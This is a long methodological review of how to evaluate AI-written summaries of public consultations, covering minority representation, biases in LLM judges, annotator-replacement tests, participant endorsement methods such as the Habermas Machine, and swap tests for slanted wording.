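One definition relied on participants' own judgment of whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who said it did got lower representativeness scores from every model's summaries. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs, or about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 on AI.

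The other definition used software to turn each opinion into numbers and find those with few close neighbours. The software did this separately for each side on tariffs and each of eight AI topics, and selected the most unusual 10% in each group. On average, these opinions scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The gap was again about 0.04 across all ten original questions, and it was similar for every model. The gap for random groups of the same size was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance and group size don't explain the result.

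The two methods mostly found different people. Fewer than 10% of those who belonged to either minority belonged to both. The paper also gives an "intersection rate" of 1.8% for tariffs and 2.6% for AI. If these are shares of all 1,000 participants, about 18 and 26 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 and 20 expected by chance. People's sense of being in a minority therefore had little to do with how unusual their text was. One participant who felt part of a minority had written that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is a common answer. Another used AI for help with brewing kombucha, which is unusual, but didn't feel part of a minority.

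The kombucha example shows why some gap is reasonable. A short summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every hobby, and even a well-written one will match common opinions better than rare ones. To judge whether a gap of 0.04 is too large, an evaluator could ask people to summarize the same opinions at the same length and measure the gap in their summaries. The larger gap on tariffs is more worrying, because it affects people who believe most of the country disagrees with them about a policy.

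Part of the gap may also come from DeliberationJudge. It saw few unusual opinions in training, so it may fail to recognise them in a summary, particularly if the summary puts them in different words. The random groups can't rule this out because they contain mostly ordinary opinions. To check it directly, the evaluator can pick out the participants with unusual opinions in the existing 900 test ratings and see whether the judge scored the summaries lower than those participants did. The evaluator can also add a sentence that plainly states a rare opinion to one summary and a common opinion to another, then see whether the judge raises its score equally for the people who hold those opinions.

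The latest version of the paper finds that the order in which a model reads the opinions has no meaningful effect. An earlier abstract reported an effect, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites that claim. In the newer analysis, two models each summarised 500 and 1,000 opinions on the two questions, and representativeness didn't rise or fall consistently with an opinion's position in the list. In the European Parliament debates, by contrast, models represented early speakers better or ignored those in the middle. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the opinions repeat the same points. If a model skips the 500th opinion on tariffs, it has probably read the same point elsewhere, whereas each speaker in a debate appears in only one place or a few.

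All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have a smaller gap. *When Models Disagree* compares GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models on 1,260 public comments about what US shops must stock to accept food benefits. But it studies what models extract from comments rather than how well a summary represents each person, and its human labels cover only 40 comments and come from one person. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers and automated judges both rated summaries by five models as still less informative and less faithful than human ones. This evidence is indirect because the study did not measure whose opinions the models left out.

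### Order and length

A judge that compares two summaries may favour the one in a particular position. Norman and colleagues measured this bias on MT-Bench by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose the same position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also one of the most consistent judges when it repeated a comparison, so the way to detect this bias is to swap the order rather than run the judge several times.

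The bias can be much worse for summaries than for chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test on chatbot answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries from the SummEval dataset, swapping the order changed its verdict in 908 cases, and in 87% of those it chose the later summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 142 cases and chose the later summary both times in 48% of them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blind to the Human Touch* that order matters more when the two summaries are similar, as they often will be when a department compares two versions of the same tool.

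Evaluators usually handle order effects by running every comparison in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. Rating summaries one at a time avoids effects from the order of the summaries, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the criteria and of the possible scores can also influence a rating. Evaluators can shuffle the criteria and scores too.

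Recent judges seem to favor longer answers less than earlier judges did. In Norman and colleagues' study, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer of two answers won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. However, a preference for longer summaries of opinions may not be an error, because a longer text has room for more people's views. To find out which of two tools selects opinions better, an evaluator has to give both the same word limit.

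### Preference for machine-written text

Judges may also favour summaries that they or similar models wrote. Fang and colleagues had nine small models compare human summaries of about 100 words with machine summaries of similar length. The judges saw each pair in both orders and rarely chose the human summary both times. Most of them preferred the machine summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one, even if a much weaker model had written it.

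*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found the opposite. Five models scored human and machine summaries, and the researchers excluded each model's scores for its own work. Human summaries won between 70% and 95% of the comparisons with each model. These judges scored specific qualities such as informativeness, while Fang and colleagues asked theirs for the best summary, a vague question that may leave judges more room to favor a style. Fang and colleagues also used small judges, with at most about 12 billion parameters, and the human summaries in the two studies may have differed in quality.

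Models also vary in how much they favour their own work. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other models did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections of story constraints, which don't show a model's writing style. The models didn't favour their own selections when the source was hidden, but they scored selections higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. So an evaluator should remove any mention of who wrote a summary, and preferably use a judge from a different company than the summarising model.

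### Political lean

Many language models give left-leaning answers to political questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 1,540 questions from US opinion surveys. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the questions. The answers shifted to the right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, so the lean partly depends on the prompt.

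A model that gives left-leaning answers won't necessarily favour the left as a judge. *PoliticsBench* (2026) checked this with three control texts, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced. The judges were Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen for their different leanings. On a scale where positive scores mean left and negative scores mean right, the left-leaning text averaged 50, the right-leaning one −62 and the balanced one 16. If the balanced text really was balanced, these judges placed the centre too far to the right, and an evaluator who picked summaries with scores near zero would end up with ones that lean right. The test used only one text of each kind, which is too few to be sure.

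The three judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but they all gave the balanced text a similar positive score. Averaging their scores therefore wouldn't correct the error.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, checked its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, in three ways. A model from another company scored the same pairs of answers, both judges rescored some of them with the countries' names hidden, and two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judge's results. The conclusions held up in all three checks. Hiding names would also suit a consultation. The evaluator could replace "supporters" and "opponents" with "group A" and "group B" in the summary and see whether the neutrality score changes. If it does, the judge is reacting to which side is named as well as to the wording.

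### Deciding whether a model can replace human coders

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a model is good enough to serve as a judge, which correlations and kappas don't establish. The model passes if it agrees with a group of people at least about as well as a member of the group does.

At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator then leaves out one person, *j*, and checks for each item whether the model's label or person *j*'s label is closer to the labels of the others. If $\rho_j^f$ is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as person *j*, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which person *j* does at least as well as the model, the model beats person *j* if a statistical test shows that

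$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

Ties count towards both shares. The allowance ε is included because a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The evaluator repeats the comparison for each person, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts and a model judge whether each of 100 summaries leaves out an important view. The evaluator sets aside the first expert and compares how well that expert and the model agree with the other two. They agree equally well on 76 summaries, the model does better on 8, and the expert does better on 16. The model therefore does at least as well as the expert on a 0.84 share of the summaries, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 0.92. The gap of 0.08 is significantly smaller than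 an allowance (ε) of 0.2, so the model beats this expert even though the expert did better twice as often. With an ε of 0.1, the model would fail. An evaluator should therefore choose ε before seeing the results and report it with them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. None passed on SummEval's ratings of summaries when the instructions contained no examples, although two did in a smaller test with four examples. When the researchers analysed SummEval's four criteria separately, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. Consistency measures whether the source supports the summary's facts, so it is the criterion closest to faithfulness.

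Another weakness of the test is that a model can do well because it is biased. Suppose two of the three coders favour the road charge, the other opposes it, and the model shares the majority's outlook. When the evaluator leaves out the opponent, the model will match the two supporters' labels better than the opponent does. When the evaluator leaves out a supporter, the model will match the remaining coders' labels about as well as that supporter does, so it can beat all three coders.

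*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, no longer requires the same people to label every item, as long as each item has at least three human labels. The software repeatedly draws three labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if these comparisons show that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. On SummEval, alpha among people was 0.60, so it had to stay above 0.56 with the model's labels included. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54 and failed. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with the default instructions and 47% with the best instructions for each model.

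Omar and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a model which follows the larger of two groups usually passes. They therefore suggest running the test within each group, and did so with ratings of chatbot safety by people from 13 demographic groups. Four models passed when all the raters were combined, but only one passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass if people barely agree. No version of the test can detect errors that the model shares with the human raters.

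DeliberationBank has six neutrality ratings for each summary, which is enough for the newer test if the raters agree enough. It has only one representativeness rating for each opinion and summary pair, so neither version of the test can show whether DeliberationJudge could replace people in rating representativeness, the dimension behind the minority results. For the road charge, the council could recruit three supporters and three opponents and have all six rate how well a summary represents each of the 100 responses. About 100 items were often enough in Omar and colleagues' experiments. The council could then run the test separately on each group's ratings and use the judge only if it passes both times.

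## Asking participants whether a summary represents them

The council could also ask the 100 respondents whether they endorse the summary. This needs no codebook, and contributors usually know best what they meant. If the summary says that ten people wanted the charge to apply only at rush hour, when those ten had asked for a charge per mile, they will notice. Whether endorsement reveals other faults depends on what the evaluator asks and whom.

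### Member checking

Qualitative researchers have long used member checking, which *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026) defines as returning preliminary findings to participants for review, clarification or correction. The paper cites the methodologists Guba and Lincoln for the idea. Some researchers return a transcript, while others present their interpretation and invite comments.

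*Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* separates checking what one person meant from checking a finding about several people. To check what one person meant, the researcher might ask them, "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?" To check a finding about several people, the researcher asks whether participants see their own experience in it.

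Methodologists disagree about how much such checks prove. *Because my brain isn’t as active as it should be* points out that participants may misremember what they said or may have changed their minds. Its participants had a form of dementia that affects vision, so the researchers took their findings to two support groups for the condition rather than back to the people they had interviewed. The groups recognised the themes, which suggests that the themes apply to other people with the condition. But the groups couldn't confirm that the researchers had understood the original interviews.

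Rolfe, cited in *The intersection between logical empiricism and qualitative nursing research*, thinks it unrealistic to expect respondents to agree on the same themes. The article adds that member checking can reinforce differences in power. Someone who depends on a service may not want to correct the people who run it. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* (Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues, 2025) lists ten common misperceptions, including that qualitative research requires member checking. It describes member checking as only one technique for establishing credibility.

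Getting the original participants back is also difficult. Rakowski and colleagues studied the pressures that lead people around a Vietnamese national park to break conservation rules. They interviewed or met 109 people in 2023 and presented their findings to 88 people in late 2024. Fifty-two of the 88 were new, including all ten in one village. Village heads recruited the residents, and the park chose which of its staff attended. The new participants could say whether the findings fitted their village, but they had no earlier statements of their own to compare with the findings.

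### Three meanings of approval

When someone approves of a summary, they may mean that it states their own view, that it fairly describes what everyone said, or that they agree with it. These judgments can differ. A commuter who opposes the road charge may find her objection in the faithful summary and accept its numbers, yet disagree with the 60 people who support the charge. If the evaluator asks only whether she "approves", she may rate the summary low because she dislikes the result.

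Suppose the council drafts a consensus statement that supports the charge but exempts people who have no bus to work. The commuter might agree to this as a compromise, although it doesn't state her view. One of the ten people who want a charge per mile might also agree, and nobody could tell from the two approvals that the statement had left out the per-mile idea.

The three questions suit different kinds of synthesis. A summary of a consultation should state people's views and describe the whole fairly, whether or not anyone agrees with it. The best-known experiments with endorsement tested consensus statements, which do need agreement.

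### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports on experiments with the Habermas Machine, in which 5,734 people took part. A virtual citizens' assembly was a replication with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

Participants worked in groups of up to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted 16 group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The software combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and chooses the one that beats all the others, if there is one. After the software had produced four winners this way, the members ranked them. They then wrote criticisms of the top statement, ranked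 a set of revised versions, and chose between the original top statement and the winning revision.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements, so the lead was modest. But the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

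These ratings are good evidence that the machine writes statements people will accept. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers trained the machine on people's preferences between statements, and the simulated vote contributed most to its high ratings. The participants also communicated only through the mediator, so someone who rated a statement as unbiased had little independent knowledge of what the other members thought.

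Many participants also changed their views during the process and moved closer together. That may be a good result for a deliberation, but it makes the final rating harder to interpret. Someone who first opposed lowering the voting age to 16 but came to support it cautiously may sincerely endorse a cautiously supportive statement, even if it misrepresents what they originally wrote.

Tessler and colleagues therefore didn't rely on ratings to find out whose views had shaped the statements. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain the method. A regression on the embeddings of the opinions and the winning statement found the mixture of opinions that best reproduced the statement:

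$$\mathbf{s} \approx \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{o}_i$$

Here **s** is the statement, **o**ᵢ is the opinion of person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that opinion. The researchers split each group into a majority and a minority by whether members had initially agreed or disagreed with the proposal. If one person in a group of five disagreed, that person's proportional weight would be 0.2. On average, the first statements gave minorities about their proportional weight, and the revised statements gave them more.

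Giving a minority extra weight could help a group reach agreement, but in a summary it could mislead readers about how many people hold the view. Embeddings also handle opposites poorly, so a statement that mentions the opponents' worry about cost only to dismiss it could still resemble their opinions and give them a high weight.

### Objections to seeking agreement

Chooi and colleagues object that the result for minorities is an average, so it guarantees nothing to any particular group. They consider the Schulze method majoritarian because a slight majority can override everyone else. Suppose a model drafts 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half the voters prefer the insulting statement, it wins, because the method is designed to ignore the number of copies of a statement.

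They propose a rule that gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share *t* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − *t* of the possible statements to it. If a model drafts 100 statements about the road charge, the 30 opponents can block any statement if they agree on more than 70 better ones. The ten people who want a charge per mile would have to agree on more than 90. The minority could block the insulting statement because they all prefer the other 99.

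In their tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did poorly by this standard. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the voters' preferences, so the tests show how the rules behave but are weaker evidence about real groups. The veto also lets people avoid only the statements they like least. If nearly all the model's drafts favour the flat charge, its opponents can block the worst ones but may still end up with a statement that favours it. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable.

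Other critics question the goal itself. Zaghouani summarises an argument by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe that Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. According to Zaghouani, he argues that choices such as what to optimise imply a view of what deliberation is for. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas machine should account for unequal stakes*, raise a problem with any average rating. A commuter who would pay £60 a month and a resident who never drives count equally in the average, although the charge affects them very differently.

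### Several statements instead of one

When people disagree, an alternative is to write several statements that represent different groups. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to do this. Its test of fairness is based on justified representation, the principle that any sufficiently large group with similar views deserves at least one representative. With 100 participants and five statements, a group of 20 with similar views is large enough to deserve a statement that represents it.

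Fish and colleagues use a stricter version, balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of participants, *k* the number of statements, and *u*ᵢ(*α*) how well statement *α* captures the view of person *i*. Each person gets one statement from the list, *ω*(*i*), and each statement goes to about *n*/*k* people. The list fails if there is a group *S*, an alternative statement *α* and a rating *θ* such that

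$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \;\text{ and }\; u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \;\text{ for everyone in } S$$

So 20 people have a valid complaint if they would all rate some other statement "excellent" and none of them has a statement they rate that highly. If even one of the 20 has one, the complaint fails. The guarantee therefore doesn't promise that every member of a large group will feel represented.

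It also doesn't protect small groups. If the council wants five statements about the road charge, three could go to the 60 supporters and one to 20 of the opponents. The fifth could go to the other ten opponents and the ten people who want a charge per mile, and say only that the flat charge is a bad idea. This list would satisfy the rule without mentioning a charge per mile, because ten people are too few to be entitled to their own statement. They would be entitled to one if the list had ten statements. For a group of 50 in a consultation with 5,000 responses to be entitled to one, the list would need 100 statements.

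To build a list, the software looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly, adds it, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. The guarantee holds only if the software finds the best statement each time and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. In the pilot, GPT-4o searched for the statements and predicted the ratings, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

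The pilot, in August 2024, collected the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion and produced five statements. Another 100 residents rated how well each one captured their own view. The researchers then assigned 20 of these raters to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. For comparison, they did the same with five statements that GPT-4o wrote when it received all the opinions at once:

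| | Fish and colleagues' method | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

That 84 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented is impressive, but the figure depends on which statement each person was assigned. Across all ten statements and all raters, the average rating was only 2.74, between "moderately" and "well", as one would expect when statements take opposing positions. The 84 therefore didn't endorse the list as a whole, and nobody asked them whether it was a fair account of public opinion.

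The improvement over simply asking GPT-4o was also small. Neither list had a group of 20 with a shared complaint, but the researchers could check only whether people preferred statements from the other list. A group of 20 might still have preferred a statement that was on neither list.

The requirement to assign each statement to an equal number of people affects whether a summary shows how common each opinion is. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia describe nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A list with one equally long statement for each opinion represents all ten people, but readers could think the group is evenly divided. Their version of the rule, which limits the total number of words, would give the majority's opinion nine-tenths of the text. This version also allows for mistakes in the model's predictions,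 although the guarantee weakens as the mistakes grow.

### An audit of questions for experts

The same principle can test an existing list. In a deliberative poll, members of the public discuss an issue in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the chosen questions represented the participants.

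Their measure looks for the largest group that would all have been better served by some other proposed question. If *v*ᵢ(*W*) is the value to person *i* of the best question on the list *W*, the score is

$$\alpha_{JR} = \frac{k}{n}\,\max_{q,\,\tau}\,\bigl|\{\,i : u_i(q) > \tau \;\text{ and }\; v_i(W) \le \tau\,\}\bigr|$$

The software tries every proposed question *q* and every cut-off *τ*, and counts the people for whom *q* is above the cut-off but the whole list is not. A lower score is better, and a score below 1 means that no group with a complaint is large enough to claim a question. The first session had 57 participants and a list of eight questions, so a group needed about seven people to claim one. The moderator's list scored 0.84, which corresponds to a complaint from a group of six.

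De and colleagues audited 12 sessions from three polls, on democratic reform in the United States and on AI chatbots and agents in several countries. They compared the moderators' lists with random selections, lists by GPT-4o, and lists chosen by an optimisation program that searched for the participants' own questions with the lowest score:

| List | Average score over 12 sessions | Sessions with a score below 1 |
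|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.25 | 0 |
| Moderator | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 lists | 0.82 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 lists | 0.44 | 12 |
| Optimisation program | 0.37 | 12 |

GPT-4o's average list beat the moderator's in ten of the 12 sessions. In one session about chatbots, the moderator's list scored 2.23, which means a group of about 60 people shared a better alternative. But the program beat GPT-4o's average list in every session, using only questions that participants had written. GPT-4o's best list beat the program's in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six. The lists in the last two rows of the table have an advantage, because De and colleagues picked them with the same measure they used for scoring.

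No participant rated any of these lists. The software relied on the assumption that people value a question more if it resembles their own, and it measured resemblance with embeddings. Embeddings worked fairly well for recognising duplicate questions on Quora. When De and colleagues rescored the software's lists with a different embedding model, all the scores stayed below 1, although one rose from 0.29 to 0.86.

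The assumption seems more reasonable for questions than for opinions. Someone who asks whether a reform would increase turnout will learn something useful if an expert explains whether it would reduce turnout. But a person who supports the road charge would not feel represented by a statement against it, even if the two texts have similar embeddings. An evaluator who audits a list of opinions this way should either ask people for ratings or first check the software's estimates against real ratings.

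### Faults that contributors cannot see

Suppose the council shows the 100 respondents the four faulty summaries of the road-charge consultation and asks how well each states their own view, from 1 to 5. Assume that people give a 5 if their view is there, a 3 if the wording belittles it, and a 1 if it is missing or wrong:

| Fault | Who notices | Average rating | Average in the least satisfied group |
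|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of the charge per mile | The ten who wanted it | 4.6 | 1 |
| Charge per mile reported as a rush-hour charge | The ten who wanted it | 4.6 | 1 |
| Distorted prevalence | Nobody | 5.0 | 5 |
| Wording slanted towards supporters | Opponents and the ten | 4.2 | 3 |

The summary with distorted prevalence gets a perfect score, because nobody can tell from their own response how opinion was divided. Asking whether the summary is fair to everyone doesn't solve this, because respondents haven't read the other 99 responses. Even if each respondent read 20 random responses from a large consultation with 60% support for the proposal, the share of supporters they saw could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

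Vague text can also get high ratings. Almost everyone in the consultation could agree that the council should "keep the town centre accessible and treat drivers fairly". Fish and colleagues show how a fairness measure can make this worse. Suppose two people each rate their own specific statement 3 and the other person's 0, and both rate each of two bland statements 2. If the measure adds up each person's ratings, the bland pair beats the specific pair by 4 to 3 for both people. If it counts only the one statement that represents each person, the specific pair wins by 3 to 2. This is why their rule uses one statement per person.

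Flattery raises a similar problem. A summary could call every group's arguments "thoughtful" and "well-informed", and people might rate it highly even though it leaves out their conditions and exceptions. To measure this effect, an evaluator can show some respondents a vague or flattering version that omits their main point. If that version scores nearly as well as the full one, the ratings mostly reflect tone.

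The people who return to rate a summary may not be typical of those who contributed. Suppose 90% of the 60 supporters and 40% of the other 40 respondents would say that a summary represents them, so the true total is 70%. If half the supporters but only a quarter of the others return, 30 supporters and 10 others will rate the summary, and approval will be about 78%. Separate results for the two groups would still show 90% and 40%, unless the people who return are also happier with the summary than others in their own group.

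Recruiting new people to rate a summary, as DeliberationBank did, avoids having to bring contributors back, but the new raters only stand in for them. Fish and colleagues also used new raters, which suited their aim of representing the whole US population. But if the original 100 participants included unusually many people with one view, a list that represented the participants faithfully would get lower ratings from a new sample than a list that left out some of those people's views.

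An AI agent that approves statements on a person's behalf is also a stand-in for that person. In *Habermolt* (2026), agents write candidate consensus statements for the people they represent and rank them with the Schulze method. An agent can add a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The agents' rankings determine the winner, so how well it reflects what people think depends on how well each agent represents its user's views. An evaluator can check this by asking a sample of users to rank the same statements themselves.

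### More useful ratings and a right to object

The simplest improvement is to report the lowest average rating in any group along with the overall average. In the road-charge example, this reveals the omission despite the overall average of 4.6. The evaluator has to choose the groups in advance and make sure that enough people in each one respond. If ten groups are equally satisfied but only four people from each reply, the lowest group average will usually fall well below the true average by chance. It would be about 3.2 if the true average were 4.0 in every group and individual ratings typically varied by a point.

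It also helps to ask something more specific than whether the summary represents people. The evaluator can show people their original response, ask them to point to the summary sentence that contains their main reason, and ask whether that sentence drops a condition or adds something they didn't mean. Of the 60 people the council counted as supporters, 12 would accept the charge only with later buses. They might give the summary a high overall rating but would probably notice the missing condition if asked these questions. Showing people their response also prevents them from misremembering it, and the evaluator can ask separately whether they have since changed their minds.

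Links from each claim to its sources let people check more than their own contribution. Zaghouani proposes a system that divides a statement into short clauses and links each one to the contributions that seem to have influenced it. Similar wording alone doesn't prove influence, so the system also removes a contribution, generates the clause again and checks whether it changes. Participants could look up what their contribution influenced, or why a clause was included. Links to supporting responses aren't enough to check a claim about "most respondents", because readers also need the total number of responses and the ones that disagree.

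Zaghouani's system would also give participants the right to flag a clause that misrepresents them and request alternative wording, with a target of four hours for a reply. In one invented example, 12 of 200 participants in a discussion of urban transport want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions only "inclusive design", so one of the 12 objects that it omits their main point, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new versions of the clause, the participant picks one, and the system rescores the statement and records the change.

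This process could correct an omission that barely affects the overall rating. But the participant who objects also chooses the new wording, which might misrepresent somebody else. Zaghouani would let a random subset of participants review the final text before the whole group votes on it. Participants can force the whole text to be reconsidered if, for example, 20% of them demand it, but neither the 12 people in this example nor the ten who want a charge per mile could reach that threshold alone.

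Challenges can favour larger or better-organised groups too. Zaghouani suggests a limit of three challenges per person in each round, with up to two more for people in underrepresented groups. Under the suggested formula, the ten people who want a charge per mile would get about 4.8 each, or 48 in total, while the 60 supporters could make 180. People with more time and confidence will probably also use more of their challenges. The proposal is untested, and its planned evaluation would measure whether different groups use the right to object equally.

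Fish and colleagues suggest a check that would work without such a system. After the software writes its list, participants vote on it alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers adopt the list only if no participant's statement gives a large enough group a valid complaint. In the road charge example, someone could submit "charge for each mile driven instead" and see how many people prefer it to their assigned statement. If ten of the original opponents also prefer it, the group reaches 20 and the council has to revise its five statements.

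## Designs that can detect a small slant

Contributors can tell when a summary leaves out their own point, but they can't tell whether the tool omits their side slightly more often than the other. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this either, as the ten missing opponents in the road-charge table demonstrated. If a tool omits 10% of supporters' opinions and 13% of opponents', few readers would notice the gap in one report. But a government that uses the tool for every consultation would repeat the same gap each time.

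### Swap tests

In a swap test, the tool summarizes two versions of a text that differ only in which group they concern. If the two summaries differ more than summaries from repeated runs on the same text, the change of group is the likely cause. A swap test holds length and style constant, whereas the European Parliament study could not separate the effects of speech length and style from the effect of party.

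Comparing real texts about different groups is much less reliable. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, found that 62% and 74% of the gendered words in two large collections of news articles were male. Articles that mentioned mostly men tended to be about sport, and those that mentioned mostly women were more often about family. To see how this could mislead an evaluator, they wrote a deliberately sexist program that picked out sentences about men from sports articles and sentences about women from family articles. When they checked only whether summaries mentioned men and women equally often, it appeared to be the least biased program they tried. On one collection it scored 0.02, where zero means no bias, while a program that picked sentences at random scored 0.15. Adjusting for the mix of men and women in the articles brought the random program's score close to zero,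 but the sexist program still scored better than one that ignored gender and wrote longer summaries of sports articles.

For their swap test, Steen and Markert used 683 news articles in which annotators had already marked each person and the pronouns that referred to them. Software changed first names, pronouns and titles to make each person male or female, and produced 20 versions of every article. In one set of versions, half the people in each article were men and half were women. If the summaries mention a share *p*₁ of one gender and a smaller share *p*₂ of the other, the bias score is

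$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)} - 1$$

For example, mentioning 30% of the men and 27% of the women gives a score of 0.16. The seven models tested scored between 0.00 and 0.04, so gender had almost no effect on whom they mentioned. However, the models sometimes named people who weren't in the article, and 81% to 94% of those whose gender the software could identify were men. Many of these added people came from the original news. The models had apparently recognised the events and put back names such as Mikhail Gorbachev.

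Swap tests with famous politicians are hard to interpret, because the swapped text may contradict what the model has learned about them. Steen and Markert mention a study in which Zhou and Tan exchanged Biden and Trump in news articles and found that summarisers treated the two versions differently. That difference may come from the false statements in the altered articles rather than from bias towards either man. Consultations are easier to test, because a model is unlikely to have learned anything about a local resident. The evaluator can attach one party's name to a set of submissions, then the other's, and compare the summaries.

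Changing a label doesn't show whether the tool favours an opinion. For that, the evaluator can reverse the balance of opinion. From a large consultation, they draw 600 supporters and 300 opponents at random, have the tool summarise them several times, and repeat this with 300 supporters and 600 opponents. The results might look like this:

| Responses | Supporters' opinions omitted | Opponents' opinions omitted |
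|---|---|---|
| 600 supporters, 300 opponents | 10% | 16% |
| 300 supporters, 600 opponents | 14% | 12% |

The opponents do worse by six points when they are the minority and better by two when they are the majority. The average of +6 and −2 is 2, so the tool is slanted against opponents by two points. The other four points count against whichever side is smaller. An evaluator who tested only the first set would have reported a slant three times too large. Even the two-point slant could arise because opponents' arguments are harder to condense. Swapping the labels on identical text can help rule out a reaction to the side's name.

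A broken test would also produce a score near zero. Steen and Markert checked for this by telling one model to focus on the women in the text, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. They also found that the altered articles barely lowered the quality of the summaries. Their models are old, and each summary covered a single news article. They warn that bias could be greater when a model must choose between many documents, as it does in a consultation.

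### Finding slanted wording

Swap tests can also detect differences in wording that nobody thought to look for. For a second set of articles, Steen and Markert created versions in which everyone was male and versions in which everyone was female. They replaced the names and pronouns in the summaries with neutral ones, then had software guess the gender by checking whether each summary's remaining words were more similar to summaries of the male or the female versions of the same article. The score is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing gives zero. The highest score was 0.24, for a version of the BART model, meaning 62% of the guesses were correct.

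One reason appeared in the most distinguishable summaries. When an article reported an appointment to a powerful position, BART's summaries of the female versions sometimes called the person the "first woman" or "first female" to hold it, though the article gave no basis for this. BART did this 23 times and used "first man" only once.

To test summaries of a consultation, an evaluator can have the same responses summarized twice, labeled first as coming from members of one party and then the other, and replace the party names in the summaries with "group A". If software can still tell the two sets of summaries apart, the evaluator can list the words that differ most in frequency. A verb such as "complained" that appears mainly in one party's summaries would be evidence of slanted wording, because the responses were identical. Without the swap, the same pattern might only mean that one party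 had complained more.

### Planted faults

Planting errors in summaries can show how many an evaluator catches, as it can in a review of theme labels. Researchers take summaries that several people have checked against the responses and make copies with one error each. One copy might leave out the charge per mile, and another might replace "pointed out" with "complained about". The evaluator, either a person or an automated judge, then marks the faults in a mix of altered and unaltered summaries without knowing which are which.

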